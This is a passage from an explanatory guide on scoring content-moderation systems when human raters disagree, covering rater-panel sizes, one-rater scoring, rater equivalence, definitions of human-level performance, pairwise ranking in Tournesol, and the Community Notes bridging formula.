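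All these simulations treat each judgement as if it came from a new person. In practice one rater judges many posts, and an unusually strict rater is strict about all of them. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), draws whole raters and keeps their judgements together, rather than drawing separate ratings for each item. When the measure was how far a system is from the spread of human answers, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The total number of judgements needed for the toxicity data rose from 500 to 1,000. The best number of raters for DICES could be higher still, since 100 was the most the researchers tried.

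The follow-up also weakens the rule that measuring how well a system matches the majority takes only one or two raters per item. That held for the toxicity data, but 40 raters per item worked best for DICES and 100 for D3code. The number of judgements needed also grows quickly when the systems being compared are similar. The main results compare a nearly perfect system with one that has 30% of its answers altered at random. When the researchers altered only 20%, the number of judgements needed to compare how well the systems matched the spread of answers in DICES rose from 1,000 to 2,500. Even 50,000 weren't enough to distinguish the systems by how well they matched the majority. Leading models are often much more similar than these two systems.

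A designer can use a pilot to get a better estimate of how large a panel her own question needs. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends resampling the pilot data. She might ask 50 people to judge the same 20 posts, draw many smaller panels at random from their answers, and see how large a panel must be before the results stop changing much. She should give each rater an anonymous number and keep it with every label, because without it nobody can tell whether several negative labels came from one strict person or from several people who each disliked a post.

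She could also vary the number of raters by post, starting with five and adding 20 more when those five disagree. Only about 9% of posts with a 60–40 split would get five identical votes and miss the extra raters.

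## Scoring a model and defining human-level performance

As an invented example, suppose a designer has collected enough judgements of 100 posts to know how people in general would decide on each. Fifty of the posts are fairly harmless, and only 10% of raters would remove each one. Another 30 are middling, and 60% would remove each one. The last 20 are bad enough that 90% would. The majority label is therefore "keep" for the harmless posts and "remove" for the other 50.

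System X removes the 20 worst posts but wrongly keeps all 30 middling ones. System Y removes the middling posts, but it keeps the 20 worst and removes 10 of the harmless ones. Each system differs from the majority label on 30 posts, so both score 70%. Few people would call them equally good, because X's mistakes are all decisions that 40% of raters would have made too, while hardly anyone would defend Y's.

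The one-rater score tells them apart. It is a system's expected agreement with one randomly chosen rater, averaged over the posts:

X: (50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.9) / 100 = 75%

Y: (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 57%

A program that never removed anything would score 59%, so by this measure the platform would be better off with no moderation than with Y. Against the majority label, the same program would score 50%, 20 points below Y.

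In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers still check language models against combined labels, even though many items may have no single correct label. Other researchers leave out contested items, as Haman did in ContentBench. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested how well current models judge whether tweets are relevant to content moderation, but scored them only on tweets where two trained coders had agreed. This excluded 69 of 480 tweets from 2023. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, got 84.2% of the remaining tweets right.

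### How a score of 0.95 became 0.73

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much scoring against majority labels had overstated the performance of an earlier generation of classifiers. Their main example was a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which four to ten people had marked each comment as toxic or not. The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on this dataset, which made the problem look nearly solved.

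The researchers wanted to compare a classifier's decisions with individual opinions, but without counting slips of the finger as opinions. They defined a rater's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged the same comment many times and forgot her earlier answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often people depart from their primary label. The dataset included about 100,000 labels from people who had judged the same comment more than once. If each label has a probability *p* of being a slip, two labels from the same person will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Where 55% to 60% of raters had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 17.6%.
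2. Correct the split of opinion on each comment. If a share *s* of raters called it toxic, the share whose primary label is "toxic" is about (*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). For a comment with a 60–40 split, this gives 65–35. Slips pull a split towards 50–50, so removing them makes it more lopsided.
3. Draw ten new labels for each comment at random from its corrected split.
4. Calculate AUC or any other measure in the usual way, treating each of the ten labels as a separate correct answer.

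The team first applied this to an imaginary classifier that always matched the majority label. Its AUC was a perfect 1 on the ordinary test but only 0.73 after adjustment. The team also trained a real classifier using a popular design from a Jigsaw contest, and its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Matching the majority more often could hardly have raised that adjusted score, because it was already so close to the imaginary classifier's.

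The hypothetical classifier sided with the majority on every comment, yet it caught only 49% of the "toxic" labels. The rest must have come from people who were outvoted. The same adjustment made little difference on tasks where people mostly agree. A classifier that always matched the majority was still 99.7% accurate at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence used, but only 62.6% accurate at judging whether articles were credible.

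The exact figure of 0.73 is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers estimated slips by a different method, they got 0.81. They also tested their correction on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, so those people's usual answers were known. The correction brought the AUC only about a third of the way to its value under those usual answers.

Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) called an AUC of 0.73 the most a model could achieve, but that limit applies only to models that copy the majority's yes or no. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks comments, so a model that ranked them by the share of people who object would do better. For the 100 posts above, copying the majority would give an AUC of 0.82, and ranking by share would give 0.86.

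The classifiers in this study are long out of date, but a better model would have had the same problem, because it affected even the hypothetical classifier that made no mistakes by the usual standard.

### Two questions to ask before scoring

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) use two questions about the task to work out when it makes sense to score a system against a combined label.

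The first, which they call objectivity, is whether each item has a correct answer regardless of what raters think. Whether a scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on the raters, but whether a joke is funny does. The second, equanimity, is whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. A missed tumour is equally bad for the patient however hard it was to see, but for the hospital, missing one that 90% of radiologists would have spotted may be worse than missing one that 60% would have.

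| | All mistakes are equally bad | Obvious mistakes are worse |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer beyond people's opinions | Score against one rater at a time | Score against one rater at a time |
| A correct answer exists | Score against the correct answers | Score against one rater at a time |

The reasoning for the top row is that if opinions are all there is, a decision is good for the people who agree with it, and the share who agree equals the chance that a randomly chosen person does. Scoring against a majority vote exaggerates that share. If 60% of people want a post removed, removing it satisfies 60% of people, but the system's expected score against a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

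A designer who scores a system against one rater at a time can still use many raters. If 20 people have labelled the posts, the designer scores the system against each of them separately and averages the 20 scores, which gives a steadier estimate than using a single rater.

Resnick and colleagues recommend one-rater scoring for the bottom right of the table as a practical choice, since other formulas could also penalise obvious mistakes more than less obvious ones. In the 100-post example, wrongly keeping one of the worst posts lowers the score by 0.8 of a point (the difference between 0.9 and 0.1), and wrongly keeping a middling one lowers it by 0.2. The first mistake counts four times as much because more people object to the post, not because the post does more harm. If 90% of people would remove both a death threat and an advert for fake sunglasses, wrongly keeping either one lowers the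 score by the same amount.

Resnick and colleagues found no justified method for the bottom-left case, in which a correct answer exists, all mistakes are equally bad, and nobody has the correct answers. Suppose that raters miss 20% of the posts that break a rule and wrongly flag 30% of those that don't. A classifier that is right 99% of the time will agree with a single rater on only 74% of posts, and with the majority of five raters on 88%. Larger panels bring the score closer to 99%, but no finite panel is guaranteed to give the true figure. Larger panels don't always rank systems better either. Resnick and colleagues constructed a case in which a single rater puts two classifiers in the right order and a three-person majority reverses them, although the scores are very close.

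They think this combination is uncommon, because correct answers usually become known eventually and obvious mistakes usually matter more. Moderation may come closer to it than they suggest. A platform could reasonably hold that its policy gives one right answer for each post and that all breaches count equally, which is roughly how the makers of CoPE treated their policies. Resnick and colleagues advise getting correct answers for at least a sample of items. For a written policy, that could mean asking the people who wrote it to rule on a few hundred posts. If they can't agree about some of them, the policy probably has no single right answer for those posts, and the case for one-rater scoring applies again.

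### Putting people through the same test

A score of 75% is better than it sounds, because people don't score very well either. To score a person in the same way as System X, the designer compares that person's answers with those of another randomly chosen rater. On a harmless post, both say "keep" 81% of the time and both say "remove" 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. They also agree on 82% of the worst posts, but on only 52% of the middling ones (0.6² + 0.4²). Over all 100 posts, one person scores 73%.

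A panel of three that decides by majority vote does better than one person, because two people rarely make a mistake or hold an unusual opinion on the same clear post. The panel keeps a harmless post 97.2% of the time and scores 77.3% overall. The best possible system, which always takes the more popular side, scores 81%.

| Who decides | Match with the majority label | One-rater score |
|---|---|---|
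| System Y | 70% | 57% |
| A program that keeps everything | 50% | 59% |
| One person | 81% | 73% |
| System X | 70% | 75% |
| Majority of three people | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Majority of five people | 89.9% | 78.6% |
| The best possible system | 100% | 81% |

X outscores one person. It also outscores a panel of two, because two people who toss a coin when they disagree score the same 73% as one. A panel of three outscores X. A system's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that outscores it, so X's is three.

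Resnick and colleagues also allow rater equivalence to be a fraction. They plot the expected score against the size of the panel, join the points with straight lines to make what they call a power curve, and find where the curve reaches the system's score. X's rater equivalence is about 2.5, which would mean using three people on roughly half of the posts and two on the rest. Y's is zero, since a program that uses no ratings from the panel outscores it.

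Whether X is as good as a person depends on which of the two columns of scores we use. By majority label, one person beats X by 11 points, because she gets 60% of the middling posts "right" and X gets none. By one-rater score, X beats her by two points. It still does worse than her on the middling posts (40% against 52%), but it never removes a harmless post or keeps an awful one, while people sometimes do both.

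Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing how often a system matches the majority label with how often two people agree. Here, that would mean comparing X's 70% with the 73% agreement between two people, which would suggest that X falls short of a person.

Combining a panel's votes badly can make the panel look worse than it is, and the system look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues tested how well votes on Reddit predict which of two pictures people prefer. When they combined the panel's answers as well as they could, the Reddit votes predicted preferences about as well as a panel of 2.4 people. When they instead treated the raw share of the panel's votes as a probability, so that a single vote implied certainty, the Reddit votes seemed to match a panel of 11.4.

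### What "human-level" and "superhuman" can mean

"Human-level" can mean that a system's one-rater score is at least as high as that of one randomly chosen rater, which is 73% in the example. "Superhuman" is clear only when the panel size is stated, since X is better than a panel of two people but worse than a panel of three. A system that scored 81% would beat a panel of any size, because even a large panel occasionally chooses the less popular side by chance.

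A system that gives one answer per post can score at most 81%, because at least 40% of people will disagree with any answer it gives on a middling post, and at least 10% will disagree with any answer on each of the others. The remaining 19 points come from disagreements among people, so better software can't remove them. Two people agree on 73% of posts, and X already scores higher than that. Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the ceiling, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds now that models can match or exceed human reliability on some tasks.

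The best human at this task, the equivalent of AlphaGo's opponent, would be the person with the most typical opinions, who would also score 81%. A superhuman score therefore means that a system predicts people's judgements better than people do, not that its own judgements are wiser.

The ceiling applies only to systems that give everyone the same answer, so a filter that follows each user's own standard can exceed it. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested models on individual ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. The best model's average error fell from 0.75 points to 0.61 when it was given the rater's demographics, past ratings and survey answers as well as the comment.

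The ceiling also depends on how many labels are slips, meaning mistakes that don't reflect the rater's opinion. Resnick and colleagues' method leaves slips in, while Gordon and colleagues' method tries to remove them. Suppose that every rater slips on one post in ten. Then everyone actually wants to keep the harmless posts and remove the worst ones, and opinion on the middling posts is split 62.5% to 37.5%. Against these true opinions, the ceiling rises to 89% and X scores 81%. An ordinary person, who still slips, scores 79%, while a person who never slips scores 86%. X would then be better than people clicking through a long list of posts, but worse than people paying attention. Anyone who claims human-level performance should say which of these they mean.

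*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) defines "superhuman" differently. It assumes that every item has a correct answer that nobody can see. Two people who are both right must agree, so if people agree 73% of the time, they can't be right more than about 85% of the time on average (the square root of 0.73). The paper treats a system's match with the combined human label as a cautious estimate of how often the system is right. If this estimate is above 85% by enough to rule out luck, the paper calls the system superhuman. The argument relies on some assumptions about how errors are related, and it suits tasks where the answer is a hidden fact. Applied to the middling posts, it would imply that the 40% of people who want to keep them are mistaken, which is what those people dispute.

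Other tests check whether a model could replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each rater in turn on how well they agree with the remaining raters. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check that disagreement among the three rises by no more than 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 35% of the combinations they tested passed, and with each model's best prompt, 47% did. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale similar to Fleiss' kappa, which would rule out PerspectiveMod, where agreement among the expert moderators is 0.055.

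These definitions can make the same model sound very different. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) tested AI judges of adverts placed in chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 participants, or about 80%. Its rater equivalence was about two, meaning it did about as well as the average of two people's ratings. Both are fair descriptions of its performance, because averaging even two people's ratings cancels out many of their quirks.

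A model can also reach human level while being consistently stricter or more lenient than the typical rater. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that every language model it placed on a scale of human severity flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater. Neither accuracy nor a one-rater score shows this tendency, so a platform concerned about over-removal should report wrongful removals separately.

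### Scoring a predicted split

X and Y give only a verdict. A system could instead predict that 60% of people would remove a post, so the platform would know both which side is larger and that the post is contested.

The standard way to score such predictions is cross-entropy. For each rater, the system's penalty is −ln(*q*), the negative natural logarithm of the probability *q* it gave to the answer she chose. The designer averages the penalties over raters and posts, and a lower average is better. An alternative, Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual share for each answer. The table applies both to a post that 60% of people would remove.

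| Predicted share who would remove it | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.78 |

Predicting 60% gets the best result on both measures. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence much more severely, and a prediction of 100% would get an infinite penalty if even one person said "keep". This matters for language models, whose probabilities are often extreme. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna compare political parties on how right-wing they were, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

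Rescaling a model's probabilities can improve its score a lot. Resnick and colleagues found that an early Jigsaw classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia, scored by cross-entropy, did as well as a panel of 4.2 people. After they adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters saw an attack, it did as well as a panel of 7.6. The 7.6 figure is quite uncertain, because adding an eighth person to a panel of seven barely changes the panel's score. It also doesn't show that the classifier is better than GPT-5, since the tasks and the scoring were different.

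Cross-entropy is hard to interpret, though, because the score for a perfect prediction varies from post to post. It is 0.67 for the post in the table but 0.33 for a post that 90% would remove, so a system's average depends partly on how contested the posts are. The organisers of the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in predicting how people's judgements vary, dropped cross-entropy that year. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that it can behave in counterintuitive ways. The organisers used Manhattan distance for yes-or-no questions and a related measure, Wasserstein distance, for ratings on a scale. Both are zero for a perfect match. Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart two ratings are, so predicting a 5 when people said 6 gives a smaller error than predicting a 1.

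Manhattan distance has its own drawback in that it needs several raters per post. If only one person had judged the post in the table, a system would get a lower average distance by predicting 100% (0.80) than by predicting the accurate 60% (0.96). Cross-entropy rewards the accurate prediction even with one rater.

Fifteen teams entered the competition, which used four datasets. One dataset contained people's judgements of whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. Moderators often need to know this, though none of the datasets was about moderation.

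| Task | Best system | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split of opinion on irony (Manhattan distance) | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Each rater's own answer on irony (error rate) | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Split of opinion on sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 (Wasserstein distance) | 0.746 | 1.170 |

On irony, the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average, slightly better than the simple baseline's 26. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because only about five people judged each reply. Predicting individuals was harder still, and only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Even so, the three best teams overall predicted individual raters first and added up the results to get the split. Every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well this approach would work for new raters.

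Gordon and colleagues object that predicting how raters split is not enough, even when the prediction is good, because a platform still has to keep the post or remove it. A system could predict every split perfectly and still leave 40% of people unhappy with the decision on a contested post. So a designer has reason to report both cross-entropy, which scores the forecast, and the one-rater score, which scores the decision the platform bases on it.

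### When the random rater is prejudiced

If 70% of a town's raters would remove a gay couple's engagement photo, one-rater scoring gives a system 0.7 points on average for removing it and 0.3 for keeping it. The system is therefore rewarded for sharing a common prejudice. Scoring against the majority label is worse, because it gives 1 point for removing the photo and 0 for keeping it. Gordon and colleagues call this problem the tyranny of the majority. Even with a disagreement-adjusted score, the easiest way to score higher is to predict the largest group well, because that group supplies most of the labels.

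The usual reply is to report scores by group. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group of interest, using labels from its own members. To see how much this can reveal, suppose that the 30 middling posts among the 100 are about a group to which 20% of raters belong. Everyone in the group would remove them, and so would half of the other raters, which gives the same 60% overall. The two sets of raters judge the other 70 posts alike.

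| | Targeted group | Everyone else | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, which keeps the 30 posts | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| A system that removes them | 93% | 78% | 81% |

X's mistakes lower its average agreement with the targeted group but not with everyone else. Two members of the targeted group would agree on 87% of the posts, so X is far below human level for them. Two people outside the group would agree on only 72%, so X is above human level for everyone else. The overall claim that X is better than two people hides this difference. Omar and colleagues similarly note that a model can pass their test without matching a smaller group of raters, and they propose also running the test within each group.

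Group scores require enough raters from each group, and a small group may have very few. Resnick and colleagues mention that simulated raters of the kind used in jury learning could supply the missing ratings. That seems risky, because a model's guesses would be the standard for judging another model. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that language models tend to portray marginalised groups the way outsiders stereotype them.

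Even with plenty of labels, scores by group show who loses from a decision but not whose score should count for more. In the engagement photo example, the people who want the photo removed are also a group, and their score would fall if the platform kept it.

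## Combining judgements into a ranking

A platform can keep 950 acceptable posts up at once, but its feed has to show them in some order. If a resident has time to read only ten, a classifier that correctly marks all 950 as acceptable has done very little to help choose which ten to show her.

The order of those ten posts matters too, because people read from the top and stop partway down. A common way to score a ranking is to divide each post's value by log₂(*k* + 1), where *k* is its position. The first post counts in full, the second counts 63% and the tenth 29%, so wrongly swapping the first two lowers the score about 30 times as much as wrongly swapping the ninth and tenth. A designer therefore needs scores fine enough to separate very good posts from good ones, and has to build them from the judgements of people who disagree.

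### Comparing posts two at a time

A researcher could ask raters to mark each post out of ten and average the marks. But if Ann never gives more than 6 and Ben never gives less than 7, any post judged only by Ben will beat any post judged only by Ann. Asking which of two posts should rank higher avoids this problem, since a strict rater and a generous one can give the same answer. *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2011) adds that data on pairs has fewer gaps. Netflix's viewers had rated only about 1% of the possible viewer-film combinations, but their ratings allowed a comparison for all but 0.22% of pairs of films.

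The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each post *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

The gap between two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose raters prefer the library notice to the bike-lane insult in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the notice scores ln 3, or about 1.1, above the insult. If the insult beats an advert by the same margin, the notice scores about 2.2 above the advert. The model then predicts that raters would prefer the notice to the advert 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), even if nobody has compared the two. The designer can check this prediction by asking some people to compare them.

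Chess ratings use much the same idea, with games in place of comparisons. But a chess game has a winner, whereas a 75% preference for the notice can describe two different situations. Everyone might prefer the notice three times out of four, or three quarters of people might always prefer it while the rest never do. The gap is 1.1 in both cases, but in the second the ranking goes against the same quarter of raters every time.

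Raters' combined preferences may not form a single ranking. If a third of raters rank three posts A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The model would give all three posts the same score.

### How Tournesol ranks videos

Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and uses their answers to recommend videos on its website and through a browser extension. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024) describes the procedure, which keeps a separate set of scores for each person and combines them only at the end, so that it remains possible to see who disagrees with whom.

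It first sets how much each account's vote counts, because anyone can open a hundred accounts. Users with an email address from an organisation that verifies its members' identities, such as the World Health Organization, start with a trust score of 1. A Proton Mail address gives no trust by itself, but trusted users can vouch for others. Someone with a trust score of 1 who vouches for *k* people passes 0.8/(5 + *k*) to each, so a single friend gets 0.13 and a hundred fake accounts get 0.76 in total. The fake accounts can also vouch for each other, but the team proved that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the system.

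Untrusted accounts still have a small influence. On a video that 20 fully trusted people have judged, all the untrusted accounts together can count for at most four votes, so a thousand of them would have 0.004 of a vote each.

Contributors choose any two videos and move a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely, and how strongly. A generalised Bradley–Terry model turns each person's comparisons into scores. It can use the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

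Those scores aren't yet comparable between users, because someone who compares only excellent documentaries and someone who compares only bad ones will produce similar numbers. Tournesol uses the videos that people have in common to put everyone on one scale, with up to 100 of the most active trusted users as the reference. Suppose Ann, a reference user, scores two videos 1 and 2, and Ben scores the same two −1 and 1. The gap between his scores is twice as wide as hers, so the software halves his scores and adds 1.5 to match them to hers. A third video that Ben scored 5 becomes a 4.

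In the last step, Tournesol combines everyone's scores for each video. It aims for the level that 80% of the voting power meets or exceeds, rather than the average, and pulls the result towards zero when few people have voted. Suppose six people give a video 3 and four give it −2, while all ten give another video 0.5. The first video has the higher average (1.0 against 0.5), but Tournesol ranks the second higher because nobody dislikes it. The pull towards zero limits the effect of one full vote on a score to 0.1, or about 10 points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100.

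### Tournesol as alignment research

*Tournesol* (2021), the founding paper, calls the project a quest for a secure and trustworthy database of human judgements. The project's founders argue that recommenders are already among the most influential AI systems, and that nobody can align them with what people want if the record of what people want is full of fakes. In an earlier version of the *Solidago* paper, with figures up to August 2023, Hoang and colleagues pointed out that even if only 0.1% of recommendations concern subjects like vaccines or wars, that is millions of sensitive decisions a day. They hope the same procedure could govern other algorithms.

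A critic could still doubt that Tournesol has much to offer alignment. A good record of preferences doesn't make a powerful system act on them, and YouTube has no obligation to use Tournesol's. The contributors are volunteers who cared enough about recommendations to join, and we have no reason to expect them to want what most viewers want. The project's managers also choose the trusted email domains by hand, and Hoang and colleagues say future work should open this choice to the community.

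The data are also thin. By the 2024 revision, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos, an average of about 19 comparisons per user and 11 per video. The team tested accuracy on simulated users, whose true preferences it knew, and did not collect systematic feedback from real users. Its work on fake accounts seems more useful to other designers than the scores, since any public ranking that people can vote on will attract fake accounts.

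### Approval from both sides

Tournesol's final step favours videos that few people dislike. Bridging also takes into account who dislikes them. Suppose a town has two political sides of equal size, and there are two posts about the bike lane.

| | Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post Q | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

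Ranking by average approval puts P first, while ranking by the lower of the two approvals puts Q first. If P's supporters made up 80% of the town, P's average would rise to 74% and Q's would stay at 45%. The lower-of-two rule would still put Q first, so a side can't win under that rule by being larger.

A randomly chosen resident is more likely to approve of P than Q, so a system that bridges by putting Q first will do worse on the one-rater score than one that doesn't. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, justify bridging despite this by its effect on what people write. Feeds that reward attention also reward inflammatory posts, whereas an author who needs approval from opponents has a reason to address them fairly. Bridging can also help a platform judge quality. If people tend to approve of whatever their own side posts, approval from the other side is better evidence that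 a post has merit.

Ovadya and Thorburn's goal is more understanding and trust across divides. They treat approval by both sides as a proxy for that goal, not as the goal itself. They don't aim for everyone to agree, and readers can approve of a post they still think is wrong.

The lower-of-two rule is also only one way to bridge. It would rank a post with 46% approval on both sides above one with 95% and 45%, an ordering few people would choose. A softer rule could multiply the two approval rates, which gives 0.21 for the first post and 0.43 for the second. This rule would still rank Q above P (0.20 against 0.09).

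### The Community Notes formula

The best-known bridging system decides which corrections appear under posts on X. Volunteers write short notes on posts that they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The method comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

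predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this user is. The user's viewpoint and the note's are positions on the same line, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness after allowing for its appeal to one side. X shows the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

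In an invented example, μ is 0.2 and two users of average generosity have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8.

| | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Rating from first user | Rating from second user | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | No |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |

The one-sided note has the biggest fan, but only the bridging note passes.

The software estimates all these terms from the ratings alone, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It finds the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each *i* term and of μ, but only 0.03 times the square of each *f* term. Because general helpfulness is penalised five times as heavily as viewpoint, the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. A note can get a high *i*ₙ only if people with different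 viewpoints rate it well.

A score of −0.08 or lower marks a note as unhelpful, and a note that scores between the two thresholds needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still gives these thresholds, though X now runs several related models and checks in addition to this one. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

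### How well Community Notes works

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared their method with an earlier rule that chose notes if 84% of raters found them helpful. In a survey experiment, people who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the new method reduced agreement by 41%. Republicans found these notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. The team used this survey to pick its algorithm, so the results probably overstate how well the algorithm performs. In a later survey, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26%.

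So the notes that pass are good on the whole, but few pass. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 10.85% of 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Meta, which built its own version on X's open-source algorithm, publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*.

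*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of the notes displayed up to mid-2024 later stopped being shown. Once a note became visible, people who usually agreed with its author tended to rate it up, while people who usually disagreed tended to rate it down. Some of those notes may have deserved removal, but the analysis suggests that backlash from people who usually disagreed with the author was a substantial cause.

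Other notes come too late. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce a post's spread but often appear after its most viral stage. Many posts never get a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 189 posts that made false claims about the US midterm elections. Only 13 had a note. That count doesn't show whether raters failed to agree on the other 176 or nobody had written a suitable note.

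It is often acceptable to leave a post without a correction, since a wrong note does more damage than no note. Ranking a feed doesn't allow a similar omission, because some post has to appear first.

### What bridging can bury

If the notice about library hours gets 60% approval from both sides of the town, it will outrank P, Q and nearly every other post about the bike lane. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that a bridging feed might fill up with cat videos in the same way, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns of generic content that pleases everyone and says little. Community Notes mostly avoids this problem because a note has to address a particular post. A feed could limit it by comparing only posts on the same subject, or by making bridging one part of the score.

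Justified complaints are harder to protect. Suppose a wheelchair user posts that the new lane's kerbs have cut off her route to the shops. 80% of the lane's opponents approve of the post, but only 20% of the lane's supporters do, because it makes their project look bad. The lower-of-two rule gives her post 20%, even though everything in it is true. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) similarly objects that requiring agreement lets partisans block factual corrections that hurt their side. The article argues for a larger role for professional fact-checkers, but the objection is valid regardless of that aim.

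Both sides can also share a prejudice. If 70% of each side would remove the gay couple's engagement photo, bridging will push it down just as a majority vote would. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this problem and the argument that some social change has needed conflict. They suggest extra constraints on what a system may bridge. Those constraints would have to come from outside the approvals, much as the Delphi team had to bring in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

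Pressure towards consensus may affect the raters as well. The original Birdwatch method excluded anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time. This removes careless people and vandals, but also some people who are regularly outvoted. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that such rules push minority raters towards the majority view and propose weighting raters by reliability instead.

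### Where the sides are drawn

A bridging score depends on which division the designer wants to bridge. Suppose the town's young and old residents are equally common on both political sides. Approval of P doesn't depend on age, but 85% of young people and only 5% of old people approve of Q.

| Sides defined by | P's lower approval | Q's lower approval | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10% | 45% | Q |
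| Age | 50% | 5% | P |
| Both (four groups) | 10% | 5% | P |

Nobody has changed an opinion, yet Q has gone from the post that unites the town to the one that divides it most.

Community Notes finds the main line of disagreement in the ratings, so nobody has to choose the groups, but it uses only one such line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and allowed two lines of disagreement. The first roughly matched the divide between left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and it mattered most for notes about Covid and Ukraine. Adding the second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third barely helped.

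They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and X would not have published them using a two-line model under its current rule either. But the one-line model records them only as weakly polarised and not very helpful, and doesn't show that one group of raters thought well of them.

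It isn't obvious what X should do about this. X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both dividing lines, but accepting agreement across either one would let through notes that split people badly along the other. A town whose main dispute is between drivers and cyclists might not want to use either line. Anyone who builds a bridging benchmark therefore has to publish how it defines the sides, and ideally show how the ranking changes under another reasonable definition.

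## Running a prize contest

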